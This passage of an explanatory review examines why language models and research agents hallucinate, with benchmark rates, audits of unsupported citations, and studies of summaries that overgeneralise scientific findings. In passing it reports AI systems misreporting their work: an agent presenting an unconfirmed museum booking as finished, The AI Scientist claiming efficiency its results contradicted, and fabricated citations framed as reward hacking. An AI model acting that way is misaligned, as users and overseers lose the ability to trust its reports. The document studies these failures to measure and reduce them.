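The safeguard cut wrong answers for every model, by two thirds or more for three of them, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated rubric, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the safeguard there to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

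Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### Objections, and failures the theory does not explain

Kate Soule of IBM objects in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model which says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful either. The scoring rule partly addresses this, since constant abstention earns zero and any model that answers only when its confidence really exceeds t earns more. But the rule doesn't settle who should choose t. A wrong acronym does a user far less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift, and Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to abstain well when a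 benchmark includes the threshold and still guess in ordinary use.

Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less during pretraining might have other undesirable consequences.

Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads the 2025 paper as OpenAI acknowledging that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical architecture of LLMs. The paper proves something weaker, a bound on calibrated models after pretraining. Storchan is still right that as agents take on longer tasks, the number of claims to check grows beyond what people can examine one by one.

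A more technical objection, which the theory paper *Innovation* (2026) notes, is that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the distribution of training documents can produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it generates a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The later theorem requires only that the training text contain no errors, so V can include true statements that no document makes. Someone still has to decide what belongs in V, which raises the same disagreement over definitions.

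The theory explains most about errors on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, and much less about an agent's other errors. In the trial summary, the agent wrote 210 adults where the report gave 120. A gap in the training data doesn't explain this error, because the right figure was in the model's input. The general theorem still applies, since a question can include a document, but it only relates the error to the model's failure to recognise 210 as wrong, which is equally unexplained.

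Reasoning errors are similar. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter, counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error to a poor model of the task, partly because LLMs process text in chunks larger than letters.

Search supplies missing facts, but it does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search returns nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours a made-up answer over a report that the agent found nothing. The paper does not model a run with several tool calls, so it cannot explain why the museum agent turned "awaiting confirmation" into a finished booking.

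### How often current models invent facts

AA-Omniscience, a factual test run by the company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing separately from lack of knowledge. Its hallucination rate counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The post does not specify whether the models could search the web.

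These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Live in the Future, another blog, reports an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 alongside its 86% rate. The model therefore guessed often, answering about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstaining on about 6%.

Reports from November 2026 give a much lower hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, puts it at 4.2% on version 1.1 of the test, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. If version 1.1 keeps the same denominator, at most about 2.3% of all the model's answers were wrong. The 4.2% figure comes from a small news site, and it can't safely be compared with the June rates because the test version changed. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, likewise reports that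 benchmarks show the model is the least likely of the frontier models to hallucinate.

HalluHard tests models in longer conversations, with and without web search. It starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model adds two follow-up questions to each. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Both models date from 2025. The rates include claims that a real source does not support, as well as invented facts.

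The two tests also seem to give conflicting results on model size. The June blog post attributes the guessing to scale, but on HalluHard the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Both can be true because a larger model may have more knowledge and still guess just as readily when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply say so, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A low AA-Omniscience hallucination rate also needs an accuracy figure beside it, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

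## Claims that the cited sources do not support

An agent with web search can attach a source to every claim, but the source may not support it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that, when asked about mRNA vaccines, reported an efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a record in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The record exists, but it is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial in its text, so only the link was wrong. Checking only that the record exists would not have caught the error.

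### Four faults and the checks they need

A citation can fail because the reference does not exist, is about something else, or supports only part of the claim. A claim can also have no reference. The examples below extend the invented trial summary.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference does not exist | A link to a registry entry that was never there | Resolve the address or identifier, then search an archive or catalogue |
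| Reference is about something else | A link to a trial of another drug | Compare the claim with the title and abstract |
| Reference supports part of the claim | The trial report, cited for "the drug works for patients" | Read the relevant passage and compare scope, numbers and conditions |
| Claim has no reference | "A month's supply costs 40 euros" | Search the report for factual sentences without a citation |

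Even checking whether a cited source exists is error-prone. Jeong's first pass overcounted invented references more than tenfold because it treated a database's temporary refusals as missing records. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested an automated check on 50 citations. Database lookup alone was right on 46% of them, and adding an LLM judge raised this to 96%. However, a judge that called every citation real might have done as well on that sample. In a harder test with 73 fabricated citations, the full check found 78% of them, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The study's author supplied all the human labels.

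A real reference can still be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) examined references from several research agents and found that one of them, InternAgent-1.5, had only five hallucinated entries, but about 40% of its valid references came from unrelated fields.

Partial support requires the closest reading. It includes overgeneralisation and sentences that state two facts when the source contains only one. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, gives the example of a report that cites a real authority but leaves out a limiting condition. To find missing references, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) asks an LLM whether each sentence makes a factual claim that needs a citation. The instructions exempt introductions and summaries of claims that already have a citation, so this check also involves some judgment.

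### Invented references in commercial systems

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often cited web addresses do not exist. They requested every address cited in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. If a request failed, they searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted an address with an archived copy as stale (a real page that has gone offline) and one without a copy as invented. They did not count "403" errors as failures, since websites often return these to automated visitors while still serving the page to people.

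| System | Addresses | Invented | Stale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
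| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which produced nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. All ten systems are now old.

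The researchers also tested three models on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. The published rates for this test combine invented and stale addresses. They range from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and vary more across fields within a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower. The archive has never captured some real pages, and their method counts those pages as invented once they go offline, which would raise the estimates.

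In their correction step, the agent can run the same check using a tool called urlhealth. The tool classifies each address the agent submits as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the agent can then revise its answer. On 435 questions, the share of addresses in final answers that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

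These results leave out the unknown addresses, which made up 10% to 20% of those the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 unknown addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate holds for final answers, unknown addresses would add roughly one or two percentage points of broken links. The tool also depends on the agent using it well. GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were not live. Since urlhealth doesn't compare the page with the claim, an agent can also pass the check by replacing a dead link with a live but irrelevant one.

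### Audits that compare claims with sources

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an early audit of whether the sources research agents cite support their claims. The researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems or modes: 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

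An LLM split each answer into statements and marked those relevant to the question. The researchers then downloaded the listed sources, except for the roughly 15% they could not retrieve, and built two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it, according to an LLM judge. On 100 cases that people also labelled, the judge's labels correlated only moderately with theirs (0.62).

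The paper illustrates the scoring with an example answer that contains seven statements and lists five sources. Four of the answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 57% (4/7). One of the six relevant statements has no support in any listed source, so 17% (1/6) are unsupported. A statement that cites the wrong source still counts as supported if another listed source supports it.

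| System | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% or 40.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Gemini has two values because the paper gives 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The rates above 90% are also doubtful. Perplexity's average answer had 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and about six citations. If 97.5% of the relevant statements lacked support, most answers had no supported relevant statement. But three or four citations per answer were accurate, so nearly all of these would have to be attached to statements marked irrelevant.

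The paper's count of judgments also seems too low. GPT-5's average report has 142 statements and 18 sources, so checking every statement against every source takes about 2,600 judgments per report, or nearly 800,000 for all 303 questions. The paper reports about 80,000 for the whole study. If it counted unchecked pairs as "no support", its unsupported rates are too high.

Another audit found similar citation accuracy, which makes these figures look more solid. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 queries to four commercial systems and used an LLM to grade each pair of claim and cited source. The LLM rated the claim as fully supported by the source in 71% of pairs for OpenAI, 69% for Qwen, 56% for Perplexity and 55% for Gemini.

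Fan and colleagues also published an average score, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. The remaining shares can be calculated from this score and the share of fully supported pairs. For OpenAI's system, 22% of pairs had no support and 7% had partial support, compared with 9% and 36% for Gemini. OpenAI's system therefore had the highest shares of both fully supported and unsupported citations, and which system looks better depends on how much partial support is worth.

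*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. It checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether the page supported the specific facts. A fact failed the last check if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain. For each of the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below GPT-5.2 at 59%.

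These scores may be too low because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A source meant only for the last sentence can therefore be marked as not supporting the others. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems, including GPT-6, but graded evidence with criteria written for each task, and those grades do not convert into a share of supported citations.

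### What a gap between judges implies

Jeong's audit shows how much such results depend on the judge. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) worked on unsolved biomedical questions with ten database tools. Only about 0.7% of their 4,863 references did not exist. GLM-5.1 then acted as judge and compared each claim with the title and abstract of the reference, for 4,649 references that did exist. It found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were wrong papers, meaning that they did not support it at all. Claude Opus 4.7, as a second judge, put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. (One passage gives 28.1% for partial support, but only 46.7% brings the three shares to 100%.)

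Sampling error does not explain the gap between the two judges, because their 95% intervals (14.9–17.0% for GLM-5.1 and 9.7–11.5% for Opus) do not overlap. The judges probably differ on what counts as partial support rather than none, and medical experts have not yet assessed which is right. The choice of judge would matter under a rule that rejected any batch of references with more than 12% wrong papers, since this batch would fail with GLM-5.1 but pass with Opus.

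The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates, because both judges put DeepSeek-V4 first and GLM-5.1 last. However, GLM-5.1 may be biased towards its own references. It marked 57% of them as wrong papers, compared with 65% for Opus, but was stricter than Opus on the other two models' references. The sample has only 97 references from GLM-5.1, so this could be chance.

Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence that either is right. On a sample of 118 citations, the two model judges had a kappa of 0.755 with each other. A preliminary check by non-experts flagged fewer papers as wrong, and its kappa values with the automated labels were only 0.29 and 0.51. Judging the full text of 149 papers gave a similar rate of 16.1%, so limited reading does not seem to be the main cause.

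A study's citation failure rate depends more on how it treats partial support than on which judge it uses. Under GLM-5.1's labels, 15.9% of citations fail if partial support counts as support, and 62.6% fail if it does not. Onweller and colleagues had no partial category, which helps explain why their failure rates are much higher than Jeong's headline figure.

### How claims come apart from their sources

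Research agents usually search for pages, condense them into notes, merge the notes, and write the report from the result. Along the way, they can keep a claim but lose the passage it was based on. In a case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an agent that merged other agents' notes kept a point from one of the notes but dropped its citation to a 1992 shareholder letter.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to retrieval. Many search systems convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the query. Closeness mostly reflects topic, so a search for whether a treatment reduces a symptom can return both a paper that found an effect and one that found none. This explains how irrelevant and contrary papers reach an agent, but it explains less well why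 the agent cites them for claims they don't support, since the model also processes their text and could detect the mismatch.

Models overstate papers even when they have access to them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems the same papers and examined their claims that a paper closely matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong ones but also rejected three of the 12 correct ones. Work by van Dort and Heuss, summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), suggests one reason. In the model they studied, the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

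More searching may make citations less likely to support the claims they accompany. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with caps of between 2 and 150 tool calls. As the cap rose, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links still opened and pages stayed on topic. The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, since a model with more passages to merge has more chances to confuse them. That seems plausible, but agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The large difference between the two models suggests that how a system handles its notes matters too.

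### Linking each key claim to its evidence

Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents record the evidence for every key claim while they work, instead of adding citations at the end. The record is a graph in which source nodes hold an excerpt, an address and a retrieval time, reasoning nodes hold the inferences, and claim nodes hold the finished statements. Labelled links show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and each "supports" link has a strength between 0 and 1. A reader could then go directly from a sentence to the passage it is based on.

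They suggest four measures for such a record:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between the retrieved sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

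In the paper's example, an agent makes three claims from four sources. Only one of the three claims has a valid path, so coverage is 0.33. One of the four claim–source pairs passes the threshold, so soundness is 0.25. The agent reports neither of the two conflicts, so transparency is 0.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and colleagues respond to objections about cost and delay by arguing that automated checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim, and that finding errors late costs more. They cite an evaluation of The AI Scientist, an automated research system that claimed to have made training more efficient when its own results showed that it needed more computation. The evaluators took hours to retrace how that happened. But *From Fluent to Verifiable* is a position paper without an experiment, so it does not measure the saving.

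The fast checks can establish that a path exists. Scoring how strongly a source supports a claim is slower, and Jeong's two judges disagreed on this task. GPT-5's reports in *DeepTRACE* averaged about 200 citations, and each would need a score. Wu and colleagues reduce this work by verifying only the claims that could affect their assessment of a report, but they risk missing errors in the other claims.

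A graph also covers only the claims that software extracts from the report. *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits legal answers, has this limitation. Its human validators labelled claims that the system had already split up, so they could not detect any it had dropped.

A claim can match its cited source and still rest on poor evidence. The museum's outdated 9 a.m. opening time, for example, would score perfectly on coverage and soundness. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent can cite accurately from an unrepresentative selection of sources, and that contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

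## Conclusions broader than the evidence

In the invented trial summary, the sentence "The drug works for patients" could have a correct citation to the trial report and still mislead, because it leaves out the trial's limits (120 adults, two clinics, 12 weeks). A reader who checked the report only for the right drug and a benefit would accept the sentence.

### How a claim gains scope

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes that make a summary broader than its source. The first is from a finding about particular people to a generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some", "most" or "75%" in its subject. For example, "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" leaves open whether all patients benefit or only some. The other two changes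 are from past to present tense and from description to advice. A summary can also drop a hedge or a condition without making any of these changes.

| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific finding to generic | A weekly dose of dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for this purpose |
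| Past to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Description to advice | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in heart patients | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach |
| Dropped condition | School groups from the city enter free on Mondays | School groups enter free on Mondays |

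The first three summaries come from LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fourth comes from the Harbour Museum example. One sentence often contains several changes. The dulaglutide summary, for example, also switches to the present tense and omits the doses, the 26-week period, the placebo comparison and the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Many of the broadened summaries kept words such as "suggests" or "may", so hedges don't guarantee a narrow claim.

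### Why the narrow claim does not entail the broad one

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so a single counterexample rules out entailment. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives a financial example. A source reports that adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter, and a summary reports only that adoption rose 12%.

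Suppose those clients made up a tenth of all users, and the number of other users fell by 2%. The total would then be 0.1 × 1.12 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.994 of what it was, a fall of 0.6%. The summary would be false even though the source is true and contains every word of the summary.

Deleting a word like "retail" from a claim about a group extends the claim to people nobody measured. Other deletions are safe, such as shortening "Ann bought a red car" to "Ann bought a car", because the shorter sentence only says that she bought at least one car. A check based on shared words will give some overgeneralised sentences excellent scores, because the words left after a deletion all appear in the source. Even a model trained to judge entailment has to notice that a phrase is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong number.

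An agent can lose a condition that limits a claim each time it condenses its material. If each step kept a condition 80% of the time, independently of the other steps, about half of the conditions would survive three steps (0.8³ = 0.51). Peters and Chin-Yee measured a single step, from a text to its summary.

### How often chatbots broadened scientific findings

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. One prompt asked only for a summary, another included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and a third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

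Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication coded the source texts and the summaries. They marked a text as "generalised" if at least one of its result claims was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, applied the same criteria to 100 texts. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so the coding was quite reliable.

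However, the coders judged the form of a claim, not whether the evidence justified it. Their criteria would miss a dropped condition if the sentence was already generic and in the present tense. If a source contained one broad conclusion, its summary could be even broader and still fall in the same category.

Of the 100 science-journal abstracts, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, which left little room for an increase, whereas only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts did. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added 30 generalised conclusions on the medical abstracts but only three on the others. The researchers tested the newer models only on medical abstracts, so the table uses the medical results for every model. It shows how many percentage points each model's rate of generalised conclusions rose above the 20% in the source abstracts.

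| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
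| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | Not tested | Not tested |

The paper's best-known figure is that the worst models, ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. That range covers all three prompts. With the accuracy prompt alone, it was 60–73%.

The table shows net changes, so a model with a figure near zero may still have made errors of scope. Over all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 introduced a broad conclusion into 10 summaries and removed a broad conclusion from 13. Narrowing a claim can also misrepresent a source, but most models did this much less often than they broadened claims. For example, LLaMA 3.3 with the simple prompt broadened the conclusions of 71 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of two.

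Claude models had the lowest rates, and none differed significantly from the source abstracts, but this overstates their contrast with other models. With the simple prompt, Claude's net rise went from −1 to 11 to 20 points across its three versions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one point below ChatGPT-4.5. The paper counts six models that overgeneralised significantly, but one of them, ChatGPT-4.5, has a p-value of 0.047, which misses the paper's corrected threshold of 0.025 for this analysis and leaves five.

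Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that newer models did worse partly because of how developers train them. Human raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable, so a model tuned on their ratings would learn to leave out the limits of a finding. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release about the study, adds that models may copy the habit from scientists, who also generalise too readily. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

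### Asking for accuracy, and lowering the temperature

Across the models, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek had the largest change, rising from 26 to 67 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 11 to 4. The step-by-step prompt had no significant overall effect.

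Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one, but they stress that the comparison is speculative. Length could also play a part, because a single broad claim was enough to mark a summary as generalised. If the prompt drew longer summaries, they would have had more chances to include such a claim, and the regression did not control for length. The study also tried only one wording, a general request not to be inaccurate. An instruction that named the limits to preserve (the people, the dose, the duration) might work differently.

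Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting for important work, but many chatbot websites do not let users change it. Their other suggestions include having developers add a hidden instruction telling the model to report results in the past tense.

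The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the rates can't be applied to models released since. The rates varied so much between models and prompts that it is hard to guess even whether newer models' rates would be higher or lower.

### Why an odds ratio of 4.85 is not "five times as likely"

For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise research for other experts. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds ratio for broad generalisations in the models' summaries compared with the human ones was 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University describes the chatbots as "nearly five times as likely" to produce such generalisations, and the paper's abstract uses similar words.

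The figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If a share p of summaries contains a broad conclusion, the odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the human summaries contain one. The human odds are then 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives the models odds of 3.23, which is a probability of 3.23/4.23, or about 76%. The models would then be 1.9 times as likely as the humans to produce a broad conclusion.

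| Illustrative human rate | Model rate at an odds ratio of 4.85 | Times as likely |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 92% | 1.3 |

"Five times as likely" is roughly right only if the humans rarely drew broad conclusions. If they did so 40% of the time, the models' rate would have to be 200%, which is impossible. The temperature result needs the same care because it also compares odds rather than rates. If half the summaries at temperature 0.7 were generalised, 76% lower odds at temperature 0 would mean a rate of about 19%, a fall of roughly three fifths.

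The models behind the combined figure also differ widely. The paper's regression coefficients imply odds ratios, relative to the human summaries, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model. The human summaries are also unusual because experts wrote them for colleagues, and such experts have less reason to exaggerate than university press offices do. The result is good evidence that these three models broadened findings more than careful specialists did, but it does not establish that they did so more than human science writers in general.

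### When a broad claim is warranted

But generics are often true and useful. Science would be of little use if nobody generalised from a sample, and a patient wants to know what a drug does now rather than what it did for 120 other people. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generalisations are essential to science when the evidence warrants them, and that generics can make findings easier to understand.

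They reply that the user asked for a summary, so the summary should be judged against the source. The scientists may have worded a conclusion narrowly because their evidence supported nothing broader, and a summariser that broadens it attributes to them a claim they did not make, even if that claim is true.

That reply is convincing for summaries but applies to fewer of an agent's other tasks. If a user asks whether statins prevent heart attacks, the relevant evidence is the whole body of trials, and a confident general answer may be right. The agent should then cite equally broad evidence, such as a review of many trials. It would be an error to support the general conclusion by citing only one trial.

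Another defence of generics is that informed readers supply the missing limits themselves. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different readers interpret generics. They recruited 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

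The study used three versions of each of 18 research conclusions: a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Every participant rated one version of each conclusion on five-point scales, including how widely it applied and how credible it was. People and models together rated how widely the conclusions applied 0.36 points lower for past-tense versions than for generics, and 0.30 points lower for hedged versions.

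The table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists in the relevant fields interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople did, and both models interpreted them more broadly. Psychologists and biomedical researchers also rated generics and past-tense claims further apart than laypeople did. They should have rated the two about the same if they were mentally adding qualifications to the generics, so they did not seem to be doing that. Peters and colleagues conclude that these experts notice how broad a generic is and distrust it. Scientists who write generics for the public may wrongly expect readers to be equally cautious.

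The results also weaken the case for using past-tense summaries to prevent overgeneralisation. Laypeople rated past-tense conclusions as much more widely applicable than the scientists did, and only somewhat less widely applicable than generics. Changing "was effective" to "is effective" may therefore mislead lay readers less than the 2025 coding implies, because many of them already read "was effective" broadly. One participant pointed out that "was" can create the opposite mistake, by suggesting that a treatment no longer works.

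Participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of those who gave a preference, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 responses, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek chose it in 2 of 50.

These ratings are consistent with the idea that models write generics because they associate them with strong evidence. But they do not replicate the 2025 experiment on newer models, because neither model had to summarise anything. Fifty responses from one chatbot are repeated samples of a single system, so they are weak evidence about other models. Some of the high ratings may also have been reasonable, since DeepSeek often justified its ratings by referring to related findings or scientific consensus.

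### Scoring overstatement in research papers

A detector for overstated conclusions has to compare the strength of a claim with the strength of its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for machine-learning papers. It takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, finds relevant passages, tables and figures in the body, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short reason.

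The data came from 872 papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. The researchers used only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, to reduce the effect of disagreements between reviewers. Eight language models extracted 10,641 claims and the evidence for them. The models then scored the claims, first from the paper's content alone and then with each peer review added. The average of these scores became the reference label for testing. Adding a review raised a score by only 0.028 on average.

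Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field checked the labels by each rating 30 sets of claims and evidence from 1 to 5. Agreement between the models' scores and the human ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. James and colleagues call this substantial. That level of agreement is encouraging for such a subjective judgment, but 30 sets per person is a small sample from more than 10,000 claims.

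They then trained smaller models to predict the labels. The best, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that processed images as well as text, was off by 0.153 on average. Training raised its concordance correlation, which equals 1 only if the predicted scores match the labels exactly, from 0.323 to 0.578. The best untrained model scored 0.493. Other language models wrote the labels, and people checked them only lightly, so these figures measure how well the detector reproduces the judgments of a panel of models.

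The main results do not show how well the detector finds overgeneralisation. An unjustified generalisation can raise the overstatement score, but so can too few experiments or missing detail about the method. A detector's scores could correlate well with the labels because it recognises when a paper has too few experiments, even if it misses conclusions that omit a condition on the finding.

A small case study comes closer to a direct test. The researchers wrote several versions of a claim from one paper and kept the evidence the same. The detector gave a score of 0.85 to the version that claimed to "formally prove" an effect, 0.6 to one that described a "consistent" effect, and 0.1 to one that presented the effect as "one of several dynamics". In this case the detector was sensitive to wording, but the edits mostly changed how certain or complete the claim sounded. A harder test would keep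 the tone the same and remove only the population or the time period, as in the Asia-Pacific example.

### A test built to provoke overgeneralisation

Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested detectors that never compare a summary with its source. These detectors estimate uncertainty from how much a model's answers vary when it repeats a task, from the probabilities it assigned to its words, or from both. One of the seven test sets, Financial Summaries, contains invented financial texts of about 500 words designed to trigger ten types of error, as well as easy control texts.

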